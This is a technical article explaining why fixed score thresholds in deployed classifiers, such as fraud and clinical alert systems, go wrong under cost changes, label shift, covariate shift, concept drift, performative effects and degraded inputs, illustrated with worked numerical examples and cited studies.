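# Data drift, model degradation and changing dependencies: why fixed decision thresholds stop being valid in deployed machine-learning systems

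## What a fixed decision threshold assumes

Machine-learning models often do the first check when a bank screens card payments for fraud or a hospital monitors patients for early signs of infection. The model gives each case a score, and a score above a fixed cut-off triggers an action, such as blocking the payment or alerting staff. The system's builders choose the cut-off based on the data and the consequences of errors at the time, and it then tends to stay the same while conditions change. The payments or patients may start to look different (data drift). The model may make more errors than it used to, even though nobody has changed it (model degradation). Another team may replace a data feed, a piece of software or a second model that the score depends on (a change in an upstream dependency). Any of these changes can make the cut-off wrong without an obvious fault, because the system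 still runs and returns scores.

### From inputs to an action

*Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, part of the user guide for the Python library scikit-learn, separates the statistical problem of estimating a probability from the decision problem of what to do about it. For the statistical problem, the model takes the inputs x for one case and returns a score s(x), usually a number between 0 and 1 that people read as the probability of some event. The system then acts if s(x) is at or above a threshold t, and otherwise does nothing. The library's default threshold is 0.5, which the guide describes as a poor choice for most uses. In the guide's insurance example, the threshold that served the business best was near 0.02.

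The threshold, t, is a point on the scale of scores, while the decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the action changes. Take a fraud model with two inputs, the amount of a payment and its distance from the customer's home. All the combinations of amount and distance that score exactly t form a curve, and the system blocks the payments on one side of it. Retraining the model without changing t moves the curve, because different payments now score t. Raising t also moves the curve, even if the model stays the same. If neither the model nor t changes, changes in the world don't move the curve, but they can change how many payments fall on each side and how many of those on each side are fraudulent.

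### The threshold that costs least

Where should t lie? Suppose that a case has probability p of being an event, that a false alert costs c_FP, that a missed event costs c_FN, and that a correct decision costs nothing. An alert goes wrong only if there is no event, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. Silence goes wrong only if there is one, so its expected cost is p × c_FN. The alert is the cheaper choice, or at least no dearer, when

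(1 − p) × c_FP ≤ p × c_FN,

and collecting the terms in p gives

p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

If a missed event costs nine times as much as a false alert, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.10. If the costs are equal, it is 0.5, so keeping that default in effect treats the two errors as equally bad. In a worked example from the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021), false positives cost four times as much as misses, and the threshold rises to 0.8. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the rule for any sensible table of costs and points out that, for the decision, the table reduces to a single number. That number depends only on the ratio of the costs, so doubling all of them leaves the threshold unchanged.

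The derivation uses the true probability p, which nobody knows. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that if the decision can depend only on the score, and the score is calibrated (defined in the next part), the best rule is to treat the score as the true probability and use the same threshold.

The cost ratio is itself a judgement, and experts disagree about it. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, so that surgeons can choose between conservative and advanced surgery. Doctors often use a threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. When consulted, clinicians from different countries gave thresholds from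 5% (up to 19 unnecessary operations per necessary one) to 40% (up to 1.5).

Costs can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's card-payment example, the bank loses $20 in customer annoyance when it refuses a legitimate payment and gains $20 when it refuses a fraudulent one. It loses the whole amount when it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2% of the amount when it approves a legitimate one. On those figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment once the probability of fraud passes about 0.15, and a $1,000 payment once it passes about 0.04. A single threshold for all payments is therefore a compromise, and how well it works depends on the mix of amounts.

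In practice, many teams never write down how they weigh false detections against misses. *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (2026) favours precision in a satellite-radar detector for internal ocean waves, on the grounds that a false detection takes up an expert's time while a later processing pass recovers most chance misses. It requires the detector to find at least 80% of the waves and uses development data to pick a threshold of 0.935. If the detector's scores were true probabilities, this threshold would imply that a false detection is about fourteen times as bad as a miss. Van Calster and colleagues object to setting a minimum sensitivity in this way because the threshold that achieves it can vary widely with how common the event is.

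### A running example

Consider an alert system that handles 10,000 cases a day. The base rate, meaning the share of all cases in which the event occurs, is 2%, so a day brings 200 events. A miss costs nine times as much as a false alert, and the threshold is accordingly 0.10. At that threshold the system has a sensitivity of 80% (it catches 80% of the events) and a specificity of 95% (it stays silent on 95% of the cases without an event). A typical day then looks like this:

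| | Event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 160 | 490 | 650 |
| No alert | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 650 alerts, about 25%, are right. This share is low because the event is rare, and 5% of a very large group of harmless cases is still many false alerts. The 25% is an average over all alerts, including those with high scores, so it doesn't show that the threshold is too low. The threshold depends on the weakest alert worth raising. At a cost ratio of nine to one, that alert has a one-in-ten chance of being right, which makes the expected cost of raising it equal to that of not raising it. If a false alert costs 1 and a missed event costs 9, the day's total cost is 490 + 40 × 9 = 850. Raising no alerts would cost 1,800, and alerting on every case would cost 9,800.

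### Ranking the cases is not enough

These figures depend on two properties of the scores, discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the scores rank cases with the event above cases without it. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). If each of the 200 events in the example is paired with each of the 9,800 other cases, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the event has the higher score, with ties counted as half. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is how closely the scores match observed frequencies. If the scores are well calibrated, one in ten cases with a score of 0.10 turns out to be an event, and the average score over the whole day should be about 0.02.

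The threshold needs calibrated scores, however well the model discriminates. If a model ranked all 200 events above all 9,800 other cases, dividing every score by 100 would preserve the order and leave the AUC at 1. But no case would score above 0.01, so the system would never raise an alert and would miss every event. Van Calster and colleagues make the same point about the tumour model: after such a division, even a woman at extreme risk would be advised against advanced surgery. Smaller errors do less damage. If every score were half of what it should be, a case would need a 20% chance of an event to reach the threshold of 0.10. Cases with a chance between 10% and 20% would warrant an alert but would not get one.

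Real models differ in this way. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) cites a validation study of two cardiovascular risk models on 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. The AUCs were nearly equal, at 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but QRISK2 was well calibrated and NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20% ten-year risk, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74. NICE Framingham would select 206, many of them with a true risk below 20%, even though it ranked patients slightly better.

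A recent experiment shows that a classifier can still rank cases well on new data when its old threshold no longer works. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) tests a small classifier that uses the internal activations of a video-language model to predict whether the model has seen enough of a video to answer. On new data with a different base rate, the ranking held up, but at the old threshold of 0.5 the classifier labelled almost everything "ready". Across seven such test settings, accuracy at the old threshold was on average 23 percentage points lower than at the best possible threshold, and refitting only the threshold on eight labelled videos closed 93% of that gap. However, even the best threshold was less than 3 points more accurate than always answering "not ready".

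*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) explains in an appendix that a system making one fixed decision needs its scores to be calibrated only at the threshold, because the action otherwise depends just on which side of the threshold a score falls. Elkan had earlier given similar advice for naive Bayes, a simple type of classifier whose ranking tends to be good but whose probabilities tend to be too extreme. He recommended finding by trial the score that corresponds to the desired probability and putting the threshold there. If the base rate or the costs later change, however, that threshold has to be found by trial again, whereas an operator with calibrated scores can work out where the new one should go.

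### What has to stay the same

In the running example, 0.10 remains the right threshold as long as the following hold.

1. The inputs relate to the outcome as they did before. If fraudsters change their methods, a payment that used to carry a 10% risk may carry 30%, with the same inputs and so the same score.
2. The base rate is still 2%. A score combines the evidence in the case with how common the event is overall, and the same evidence makes an event less likely when events are rarer.
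3. The inputs mean and measure the same thing. Laboratory values, for instance, vary with the test kit, and a kit that reads higher shifts every score that uses it.
4. The software and models upstream are unchanged, including those that other teams maintain.
5. The costs of the two errors are unchanged, and so is the capacity to act on alerts.

These conditions are sufficient, but some violations are harmless. If the scores of very safe cases drift from 0.001 to 0.002, for example, no decision changes. A change in the outcomes, inputs or software alters what a score of 0.10 means. A change in costs alters how high the probability must be to justify an alert, without affecting what the score means.

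Capacity is easy to overlook because the formula has no term for it. If staff cuts leave time to check only 325 of the 650 daily alerts, and the team takes them in order of arrival, it will find about 80 events instead of 160. Unread alerts cost nothing in themselves, but misses rise from 40 to 120 and the daily cost rises from 850 to about 1,325. Raising the threshold so that only the 325 highest-scoring cases trigger alerts would catch more than 80 events, since events are more common among high scores.

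### A wrong threshold without any drift

A change in costs alone can make the threshold wrong. Suppose the organisation in the running example finds a way to limit the damage, so that a missed event now costs four times as much as a false alert instead of nine. The cases, the model and the calibration are unchanged, but the formula now gives a threshold of 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.20 instead of 0.10. For a case with a score of 0.15, an alert still has an expected cost of 0.85, but the expected cost of silence has fallen from 1.35 to 0.60. Each alert on a score between 0.10 and 0.20 now carries a small expected loss. Comparing today's inputs, scores or error rates with last year's would not reveal the problem, because none of them has changed.

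In a similar case in medicine, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidance for England, lowered a treatment threshold in July 2014. It halved the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease at which doctors should start preventive treatment, including the offer of statins, from 20% to 10%. NICE's announcement, *Taking further steps to tackle the risk from heart attacks and strokes* (2014), quoted a director who said that the drugs' effectiveness was now well proven and that their cost had fallen. *Using statins to lower CV risk*, an article in the medical trade publication Pulse, also linked the new threshold to cheaper generic statins, as well as to new evidence on risk assessment. Cost was therefore only one reason for the change. A man whose estimated risk stayed at 15% would have moved from below the threshold to above it.

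Developers who test a model at a single threshold have little information to guide them when this happens. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) reviewed papers from three machine-learning conferences and found that most relied on results at one fixed threshold or for the top-scoring cases only. It argues for measures that cover a range of thresholds and base rates.

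### An early statement of the problem

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) at Google describe the maintenance costs that build up after machine-learning systems launch. Their passage on "Fixed Thresholds in Dynamic Systems" observes that engineers often set thresholds by hand to balance precision and recall. If the model then updates on new data, "the old manually set threshold may be invalid", and correcting many thresholds across many models by hand is slow and error-prone. They also complain that software tends to store such a threshold as a bare number, with no record of what it is. They draw on experience and do not measure how often thresholds fail or what the failures cost.

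Their remedy is to learn the thresholds from held-out validation data, meaning labelled cases that the developers kept out of training. They cite an earlier Google system that blocked harmful advertisements as an example. *Detecting Adversarial Advertisements in the Wild* (Sculley, Otey and colleagues, 2011) describes a slightly different procedure for that system. Retraining a model could change what its scores meant, so the software used held-out data to convert the new scores into probabilities, which allowed the thresholds to stay the same. For a single decision, adjusting the threshold would work just as well, but converting the scores saves a good deal of work when there are many models and thresholds.

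Both procedures correct for a change in the model. Whether they also correct for a change in the world depends on the validation data. A threshold fitted to last year's cases reflects that year's base rate and relation between inputs and outcomes, so it will be wrong today for the same reasons as the old threshold. Recent cases would fix this, provided that their true outcomes are known. Someone also has to supply the cost ratio, because the data do not contain it.

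## How distribution shift moves the right threshold

Whether and how a threshold should move depends on what has changed since it was set. If the event has become more common and nothing else has changed, the threshold on the old scores should be lower, and a short formula gives the new value. If only the mix of cases has changed, the threshold may still be right. If the same inputs now carry a different risk, there may be no threshold on the old scores that separates the cases properly.

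### Three kinds of shift

Write x for the inputs of a case and y for its outcome, with y = 1 for an event and y = 0 otherwise. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the frequency of every combination of inputs and outcome. A distribution shift is any difference in it between development and use. It factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) × P(x) = P(x | y) × P(y)

The vertical bar means "given". P(x) is the mix of cases, P(y | x) is the risk of a case with inputs x, P(y) is the base rate, and P(x | y) describes what cases with and without the event look like. Each kind of shift is a change in one of these factors.

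| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of cases | The risk at given inputs |
| Label shift | The base rate | What events look like, and what other cases look like |
| Concept drift | The risk at given inputs | Possibly the mix of cases, possibly nothing |

These kinds of shift overlap, because a change in the base rate also changes the risk at given inputs. Label shift is still worth naming separately because it multiplies the odds of every case by the same number, which makes it easy to correct.

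Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define the terms more narrowly, by causal direction. They use covariate shift only where the inputs cause the outcome, and label shift (their "prior probability shift") only where the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. They place card fraud in the first group, reasoning that the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. One could equally argue that the outcome causes the inputs, since a thief's intentions determine what the payment looks like. The distinction matters in practice because the two kinds of shift can call for different thresholds.

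Other authors use these names differently. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution, which makes covariate shift one of its sources. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) also starts from the joint distribution, but calls a change in P(y | x) "real" drift and a change in P(x) "virtual" drift. It notes that earlier authors had used "virtual drift" both for changes that move the decision boundary and for changes that leave the target concept alone. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found that "covariate shift" is also used inconsistently, since some papers define it with P(y | x) fixed and at least one defines it as a change in P(y | x). In their closing list, they write that prior probability shift leaves P(y | x) unchanged, which contradicts their formal definition and appears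 to be a slip. "Data drift" usually means a change in a model's inputs, but some engineers use it for stored records that have gone out of date. Knowing only that a system suffers from "drift" therefore tells us little about its threshold until someone specifies which probability has changed.

### Label shift and the odds correction

Let π be the old base rate and π′ the new one. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability of no event, so a probability of 0.10 corresponds to odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. Bayes' theorem splits the odds for a case with inputs x into two factors:

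P(y = 1 | x) / P(y = 0 | x) = [P(x | y = 1) / P(x | y = 0)] × [π / (1 − π)]

The factor in the first brackets measures how much more often these inputs occur among events than among other cases. Under label shift it stays the same, by definition. Only the base-rate factor changes, which gives

new odds = old odds × r, with r = [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)].

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, state the same correction in terms of probabilities. They multiply the classifier's original probability for each class by the ratio of the class's new base rate to its old one, then rescale the results to add up to 1. An operator can either correct the scores this way and keep the threshold at 0.10, or leave the scores alone and divide the odds of the threshold by r, and the decisions will be the same.

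In the running example, the base rate was 2% and the threshold 0.10. If the base rate rises to 8%, r is (0.08 / 0.92) / (0.02 / 0.98), or about 4.26. The threshold odds on the old score then fall from 0.111 to 0.111 / 4.26 = 0.026, which corresponds to a score of about 0.025. If the base rate instead falls to 0.5%, r is about 0.246, the odds rise to 0.451, and the threshold becomes about 0.31.

If nobody makes the correction, the system keeps its sensitivity of 80% and its specificity of 95%, because events and other cases look as they did before. The AUC does not move either. The results of the unchanged rule are nevertheless very different:

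| Base rate | Right threshold on the old score | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are right | Daily cost | Daily cost with no alerts at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.31 | 40 | 498 | 7% | 588 | 450 |
| 2% | 0.10 | 160 | 490 | 25% | 850 | 1,800 |
| 8% | 0.025 | 640 | 460 | 58% | 1,900 | 7,200 |

At a base rate of 0.5%, the organisation would do better to switch the system off, because below about 0.7% the false alerts cost more than the caught events save. The number of alerts falls only from 650 to about 538 a day, so a manager who watches the workload would see a modest decline even though the share of useful alerts drops by more than two thirds. A case with a score of 0.10 now has a risk of about 2.7%, well below the 10% that justifies an alert.

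At 8%, more than half of the alerts are correct, a higher share than before. But cases with old scores between 0.025 and 0.10, which trigger no alert, now have risks between 10% and 32%, and all of them should trigger one. A team that judged its threshold by the precision of the alerts would see no problem, or would even raise the threshold, when it should lower it.

Saerens and colleagues tested the correction on neural networks trained on equal numbers of two classes. On an artificial dataset in which one class made up only 10% of the new cases, correcting with the true base rate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0%. When that class made up 40%, the gain was 0.2 percentage points. They also tested three medical datasets, where the rarer class made up 20% of the new cases. Accuracy rose from 67.4% to 78.3% for diabetes and from 68.0% to 79.1% for liver disorders, but only from 91.3% to 92.6%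 for breast cancer. The breast cancer network already classified most cases correctly, so there were probably few close enough to the boundary for the correction to change.

These tests favoured the method because the researchers created the shift by choosing how many cases of each class to include, which ensured that the new events resembled the old ones. Outside an experiment, a rise in the base rate often brings new kinds of events. A wave of card fraud may come from one gang using one technique, and an epidemic may bring milder cases into hospital. The inputs of a typical event then change along with the base rate, and the formula multiplies the odds of every case by 4.26 even though some need a larger factor and others need no correction. The method also requires scores that were well calibrated before the shift and an estimate of the new base rate, which Saerens and colleagues can make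 without labels if their assumptions hold.

### Covariate shift: the right boundary and the fitted one

Suppose fraud risk averages 1% for domestic payments and 11% for overseas payments, and overseas payments make up 10% of the total. The overall base rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%. During the holiday season, the overseas share rises to 70%, while the risk of any particular payment does not change. The base rate is now 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 11% = 8%.

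This is the same rise as before, from 2% to 8%, but the right threshold is still 0.10. The cost rule from the previous section compares the risk of a single case with a number that depends only on costs. If the scores equal the true risks everywhere and those risks have not changed, every decision stays right. A payment with a score of 0.05 still has a risk of 5%, but the odds correction would raise this to 18% and trigger a needless alert. To set the threshold, the operator therefore needs to know why the base rate changed as well as by how much. The number of alerts will rise steeply in either case, and a team with limited staff may have to raise the threshold for that reason alone.

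Moreno-Torres and colleagues give an example of covariate shift that does not meet their own definition, because the risk at given inputs changes. They describe two classes as bell curves centred at −1.5 and 1.5, then shift the second centre to 0.5. They say this leaves the risk at given inputs unchanged, but with equal numbers in each class, the point at which both classes are equally likely moves from 0 to −0.5, and the best boundary moves with it.

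Lu and colleagues say that a change in P(x) alone does not affect the decision boundary. This is true of the ideal boundary, which an operator would draw with perfect knowledge of the risks. A deployed model only approximates those risks, and how closely it does so depends on where its training cases lay in the input space.

A hospital model, for example, assigns one score to all patients aged 60 to 90, although the true risk is 5% up to the age of 75 and 15% above it. In the training data, four fifths of the group were in the younger part, so the average risk was 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15% = 7%. The model therefore gives everyone in the group a score of 0.07, which is too low to trigger an alert. The hospital then takes over a nursing home's patients, and the younger part shrinks to two fifths of the group. The average risk rises to 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 15% = 11%, so if the group has to be treated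 alike, alerts are now the better choice. The risk at each age has not changed. The score is wrong because the model is too coarse (misspecified, in statistical terms) to separate the two ages, and its average still reflects the old mix of patients.

The example also shows that the kind of shift depends on the choice of inputs. The change at the hospital is a covariate shift if the model uses exact age, but concept drift if it uses only the age band, because the risk within the band has risen from 7% to 11%.

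Old labelled data can reveal this kind of error if the new mix is known. Moreno-Torres and colleagues describe a method that weights each old case by the frequency of its inputs in the new data divided by their frequency in the old data. Here each younger patient gets a weight of 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 and each older patient a weight of 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. The weighted average risk of the old cases is then 11%, the right figure for the new mix. The method doesn't work for inputs that are absent from the old data.

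Even a flexible model can fail on cases that were rare in its training data. If it learned the risk of very large payments from 100 examples, and the true risk is 10%, the typical sampling error is about 3 percentage points. A score anywhere from 0.04 to 0.16 would be unsurprising, so whether these payments trigger alerts depends largely on which examples happened to be in the training data. The error did little damage while such payments were rare. If they become common, the same error affects thousands of decisions, even though the model is as accurate on any given payment as it was at launch.

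The response should depend on the type of shift. Oliveira, Minku and Oliveira (2021) argue in *Tackling virtual and real concept drifts* that methods for coping with a change in P(y | x) may not be the best for a change in P(x). After a covariate shift, for instance, old labelled cases still show the right relation between inputs and outcome, so a team that discards them loses useful evidence.

### Concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged

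Gama and colleagues give the example of a reader who is looking for a flat and then buys one. News about homes stops being relevant to this reader and news about holiday houses becomes relevant, even though the stream of articles stays the same. A filter that learned the old preferences makes the wrong choice on both subjects.

The same can happen to the alert system. Suppose the 650 daily alerts include 250 payments with a score of 0.40, of which 100 are fraudulent. Another 500 payments have a score of 0.05 and trigger no alert, and 25 of them are fraudulent. Fraudsters then switch from the first type of payment to the second. Fraud falls to 25 of the 250 and rises to 100 of the 500. Changes in the number of legitimate payments happen to offset these shifts, so each type of payment is as common as before.

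The system still processes 10,000 payments a day, with 200 frauds and 650 alerts. The distributions of inputs and scores are also unchanged, so checking inputs or scores alone could not reveal the change. But the system now catches 85 frauds instead of 160, and the daily cost rises from 850 to 565 + 115 × 9 = 1,600.

Lowering the threshold to 0.05 would flag the 500 payments that now carry a 20% risk, but it would also flag all the other payments with scores between 0.05 and 0.10, whose risk is unchanged and too low for an alert. The scores no longer rank payments correctly, because a payment with a score of 0.05 can be riskier than one with a score of 0.40. A new threshold might reduce the damage, but only a change in the model can separate the payments correctly. After a label shift, by contrast, the old scores still rank the cases correctly, so a new threshold repairs the rule completely.

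### When drift does no harm

Gama and colleagues remark that only changes that affect the decision require adaptation. The cost rule makes it possible to say exactly which changes those are. For a case with true risk p, the gap between the expected costs of an alert and of silence, and so the loss from choosing the wrong one, is

(c_FP + c_FN) × |p − t|,

where t is the right threshold for the true risk. With costs of 1 and 9, this is 10 × |p − 0.10|. A missed alert on a case with a risk of 11% loses 0.1, and one on a case with a risk of 30% loses 2. The total loss is the sum over all cases on the wrong side, so it depends on how many there are and how far their risks lie from the threshold. Cases on the right side add nothing, however much they have drifted.

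A large drift far from the boundary is therefore harmless. If a group of payments that used to carry a 40% risk now carries 90%, the relation between inputs and outcome has changed a lot, but the system was already blocking those payments and still should. Likewise, if a bank took on 100,000 customers who only pay utility bills, its inputs would be distributed very differently from last year's. No decision would be wrong, though, if both the true risk and the scores of these payments were far below 10%.

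Drift in an input can be ignored as irrelevant only if the input has no bearing on either the outcome or the score. For example, if the version number of a banking app has no bearing on fraud and no weight in the model, an update that changes it for every customer has no effect. But the model may have learned a chance association from the training data, perhaps because a few thieves happened to use an old version. The update then changes every customer's score but not their risk, and some customers cross the threshold. The hospital above is the opposite case, because exact age affected the risk but had no weight in the model.

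Two changes that would each make a threshold wrong can also cancel each other out. Suppose label shift raises the base rate from 2% to 8%, which multiplies the odds of every case by 4.26. The bank also buys insurance that reduces the cost of a missed fraud from 9 times that of a false alert to about 2.1 times. The right threshold for the true risk rises to 1 / (1 + 2.1), or about 0.32. An old score of 0.10 now corresponds to a risk of about 0.32, so the right threshold on the old score is still 0.10, but only by coincidence and only until the insurance lapses or fraud becomes less common.

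Such cancelling has to happen case by case. In the fraud example above, one group became less risky and another riskier, while the base rate stayed at exactly 2% and the average score still matched it. Even so, the decisions on 500 payments were wrong, at a loss of 10 × (0.20 − 0.10) = 1 each.

A static rule thus still works if nearly every case that still occurs has its true risk and its score on the same side of their respective thresholds, or, in practice, if the exceptions are close to the boundary. This requirement is much weaker than an unchanged distribution, so drift does not always invalidate a decision boundary. Whether it does depends on the true risks near the boundary, which nobody can infer from the size of the change in the inputs.

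### Sudden, gradual and recurring change

The speed of a change affects how losses build up. Gama and colleagues illustrate sudden drift with a chemical plant that replaces a sensor with one of a different calibration, and incremental drift with a sensor that slowly wears out. A sudden change causes the full daily loss at once, while an incremental change causes a small loss that grows. Suppose that a group of cases with a score of 0.09 becomes one percentage point riskier each month. After two months its risk is 11%, and each missing alert causes a loss of 0.1. After a year with no noticeable jump in any month, its risk is 21% and the loss is 1.1, eleven times as much.

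Gama and colleagues use the term "gradual drift" for a period in which the old and new patterns alternate before the new one takes over. If a certain type of payment carries a 10% risk under the old pattern and a 30% risk under the new one, and each pattern accounts for half of these payments, the overall risk is 20%. The right decision during the transition therefore depends on the current share of payments following each pattern.

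Old patterns can also return, as with fashions or seasons. An operator who fits one threshold to a whole year of data may get a value that is never right. Suppose the base rate in the running example is 0.5% in one half of the year and 8% in the other, with equally many cases in each. The average is 4.25%, for which the odds correction gives a threshold of about 0.05 on the old score. The right values are 0.31 in the quiet season and 0.025 in the busy one, so it would be better to keep two thresholds and switch between them. Lu and colleagues make a similar distinction for models. After other kinds of drift, researchers aim for a fast recovery, but when old patterns recur, they aim to find the best match among earlier ones.

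Gama and colleagues point out that a single unusual day is not drift. Changing the threshold in response would make a sound rule worse on the ordinary days that follow.

### Shift that the decisions cause

Decisions can themselves change the distribution. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) describes a bank that charges an applicant a high interest rate because it judges them likely to default. The higher payments make default more likely. The paper calls such predictions performative because acting on them influences the outcomes.

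Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, add that borrowers may react to the model by changing their payment habits to get a better score, which breaks the patterns the model learned. They regard the effect of interest rates as easier to fix than this strategic behaviour, since the bank could make the rate an input and predict the risk of default at each rate.

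Decisions based on a model's predictions can also change the outcomes it predicts. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe school districts in the United States that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and then give them extra help. If the help works, many of these pupils graduate, and the model's risk estimates look too high. If a district mistook this for ordinary miscalibration and helped fewer pupils, it would withdraw support from some who needed it.

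To analyse such cases, Perdomo and colleagues replace the single distribution of ordinary machine learning with a function D(θ), the distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. A model can then be good in two senses. It is stable if it is the best model for the data its own deployment produces, so that retraining on those data returns the same model. It is optimal if no other model, once deployed, would have a lower average loss on the data that resulted.

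They show the difference with a biased coin. For one choice of their parameters, the chance of heads on coins of a certain type is 0.70 plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 0.50. A forecast of 0.70 raises the actual rate to 0.74. Retraining gives a forecast of 0.74, which raises the rate to 0.748, and the process settles at a stable forecast of 0.75, where forecast and frequency agree and the mean squared error is 0.1875. A forecast of 0.833 has a slightly lower error of 0.1833, even though heads then come up only 76.7% of the time, because it makes heads more likely and the result easier to predict. For a lender, the same logic would mean exaggerating the risk of doubtful borrowers until more of them defaulted. Minimizing prediction error is clearly the wrong goal there, and the loss function should include the cost of the decisions.

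The distinction applies to alerts as well. Suppose that 1,000 payments of one type arrive each day, and that fraudsters notice how many the bank checks and go elsewhere as it checks more. The fraud rate falls linearly from 20% when the bank checks none of the payments to 2% when it checks all of them. As before, a false alert costs 1 and a missed fraud costs 9.

A bank that applies the threshold of 0.10 to last month's data will keep switching between checking every payment and checking none. After a month of full checks, it records a fraud rate of 2% and stops checking. The fraudsters return, the recorded rate rises to 20%, and the bank resumes its checks. The daily cost swings between 980 and 1,800. If the bank can check a random share of payments, checking about 56% is a stable policy. The fraud rate is then exactly 10%, so checking and not checking cost the same and the bank has no reason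 to change. This costs 900 a day, but checking about 73% costs only 847. The fraud rate is then about 7%, so each check appears to cost more than it saves. The checks save money overall because they deter fraud, but the deterred fraud never appears in the bank's data.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and the distribution reacts only mildly to changes in the model. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. Under similar conditions, stable and optimal models lie close together. A fixed threshold fits these assumptions poorly, because a small change in a score can switch the action from nothing to a full check. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of algorithms that learn from each new case converge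 to stability however the population responds. The class consists of those whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. This result guarantees stability but not optimality, and in the example above the stable policy costs more than the best one.

A system that converges can still cause harm along the way. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) cites earlier work in which heavy reliance on a model's predictions raised the false positive rate after the model was retrained on cases it had already influenced.

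It is also harder to tell whether a rule is optimal than whether it is stable. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that an operator can test for stability with data from the current model, but testing for optimality requires knowing what would happen under every other model. The bank that checks 73% of payments would have to check fewer for a while, and accept the extra fraud, to learn that its seemingly wasteful checks were worth the money.

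## When the quality of the inputs declines

The records a model scores can become less accurate while the patients or payments they describe stay the same. Suppose the share of patients recorded as feverish in a hospital's database halves. Infections may have become rarer, or the hospital may have bought thermometers that read half a degree low. The stored temperatures could look much the same either way. If infections are rarer, the readings are right and the base rate may have fallen, which would call for a higher threshold. If the thermometers are at fault, the patients are as ill as before but get lower scores, and the thermometers need fixing. Retraining the model on the faulty readings would help only until someone replaced the thermometers, and then the scores would be too high.

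Records may also decline in quality because a field is empty or its value arrives after the model has computed the score. Software may fill the gap with an old value or a default. Staff may also change what they record and which people they record it for.

### One missing value

Take a model with two inputs, x1 and x2, whose score has log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) of

−3 + x1 + x2.

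The score is 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)). A patient with x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 1.5 has log-odds of −1 and a score of 0.27, well above a threshold of 0.10. If x2 is missing and the software substitutes the training-data average of 0, the log-odds fall to −2.5 and the score to 0.08, so there is no alert. There is no error message either, because the software is working as designed. At the costs in the running example, the expected loss on this patient is 10 × (0.27 − 0.10), or about 1.7 times the cost of a false alert.

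Other faults in x2 affect the same patient differently:

| What happens to x2 | Value in the formula | Score | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and on time | 1.5 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Missing, with the mean in its place | 0 | 0.08 | No |
| Late, with yesterday's reading in its place | 0.2 | 0.09 | No |
| An ageing sensor reads 0.5 too low | 1.0 | 0.18 | Yes |
| The code −9, for "unknown", enters as a number | −9 | 0.00001 | No |

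The ageing sensor does no harm here until it reads about 1.2 too low. But for a patient whose true x2 is 0.5, giving a correct score of 0.12, an error of 0.2 is enough to prevent the alert.

The mean is a poor substitute for a missing x2 even when values go missing purely by chance. Suppose x2 is 1.5 for half of all patients and −1.5 for the other half, regardless of x1, so the mean is still 0. Among patients with x1 = 0.5, half have a risk of 27% and half a risk of 2%, so a patient whose x2 is unknown has an average risk of about 14% and should trigger an alert. With x2 set to 0, the formula gives 8%, because the risk at the average input differs from the average of the risks.

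*Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) reviews methods that average over the possible values in this way. One of them, multiple imputation, uses a statistical model of the data to draw several plausible values for each gap. Researchers routinely apply it to whole datasets, but a live system usually has to score one patient at a time, so its developers must supply the model that fills the gaps as well as the one that computes the score.

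### When a gap carries information

A missing value can reveal something about the patient, unlike the gap in the example above. Catoire and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts severe brain injury partly from whether the patient takes anticoagulants (blood thinners). Patients with a brain injury may be unable to tell staff what they take, so an injury is more likely when the field is empty. A model that receives a marker for the empty field can learn this and predict better.

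What a model learns from an empty field depends on why the field is empty. Suppose 1,000 patients arrive at an emergency department. Of the 900 who can report their medicines, 3% have a severe brain injury, and of the 100 who cannot, 30% do. If the model used only whether the medicines field was filled, it would give patients a score of 0.03 when the field was filled and 0.30 when it was empty. At a threshold of 0.10, it would raise alerts for the 100 patients with empty fields and detect 30 of the 57 injuries.

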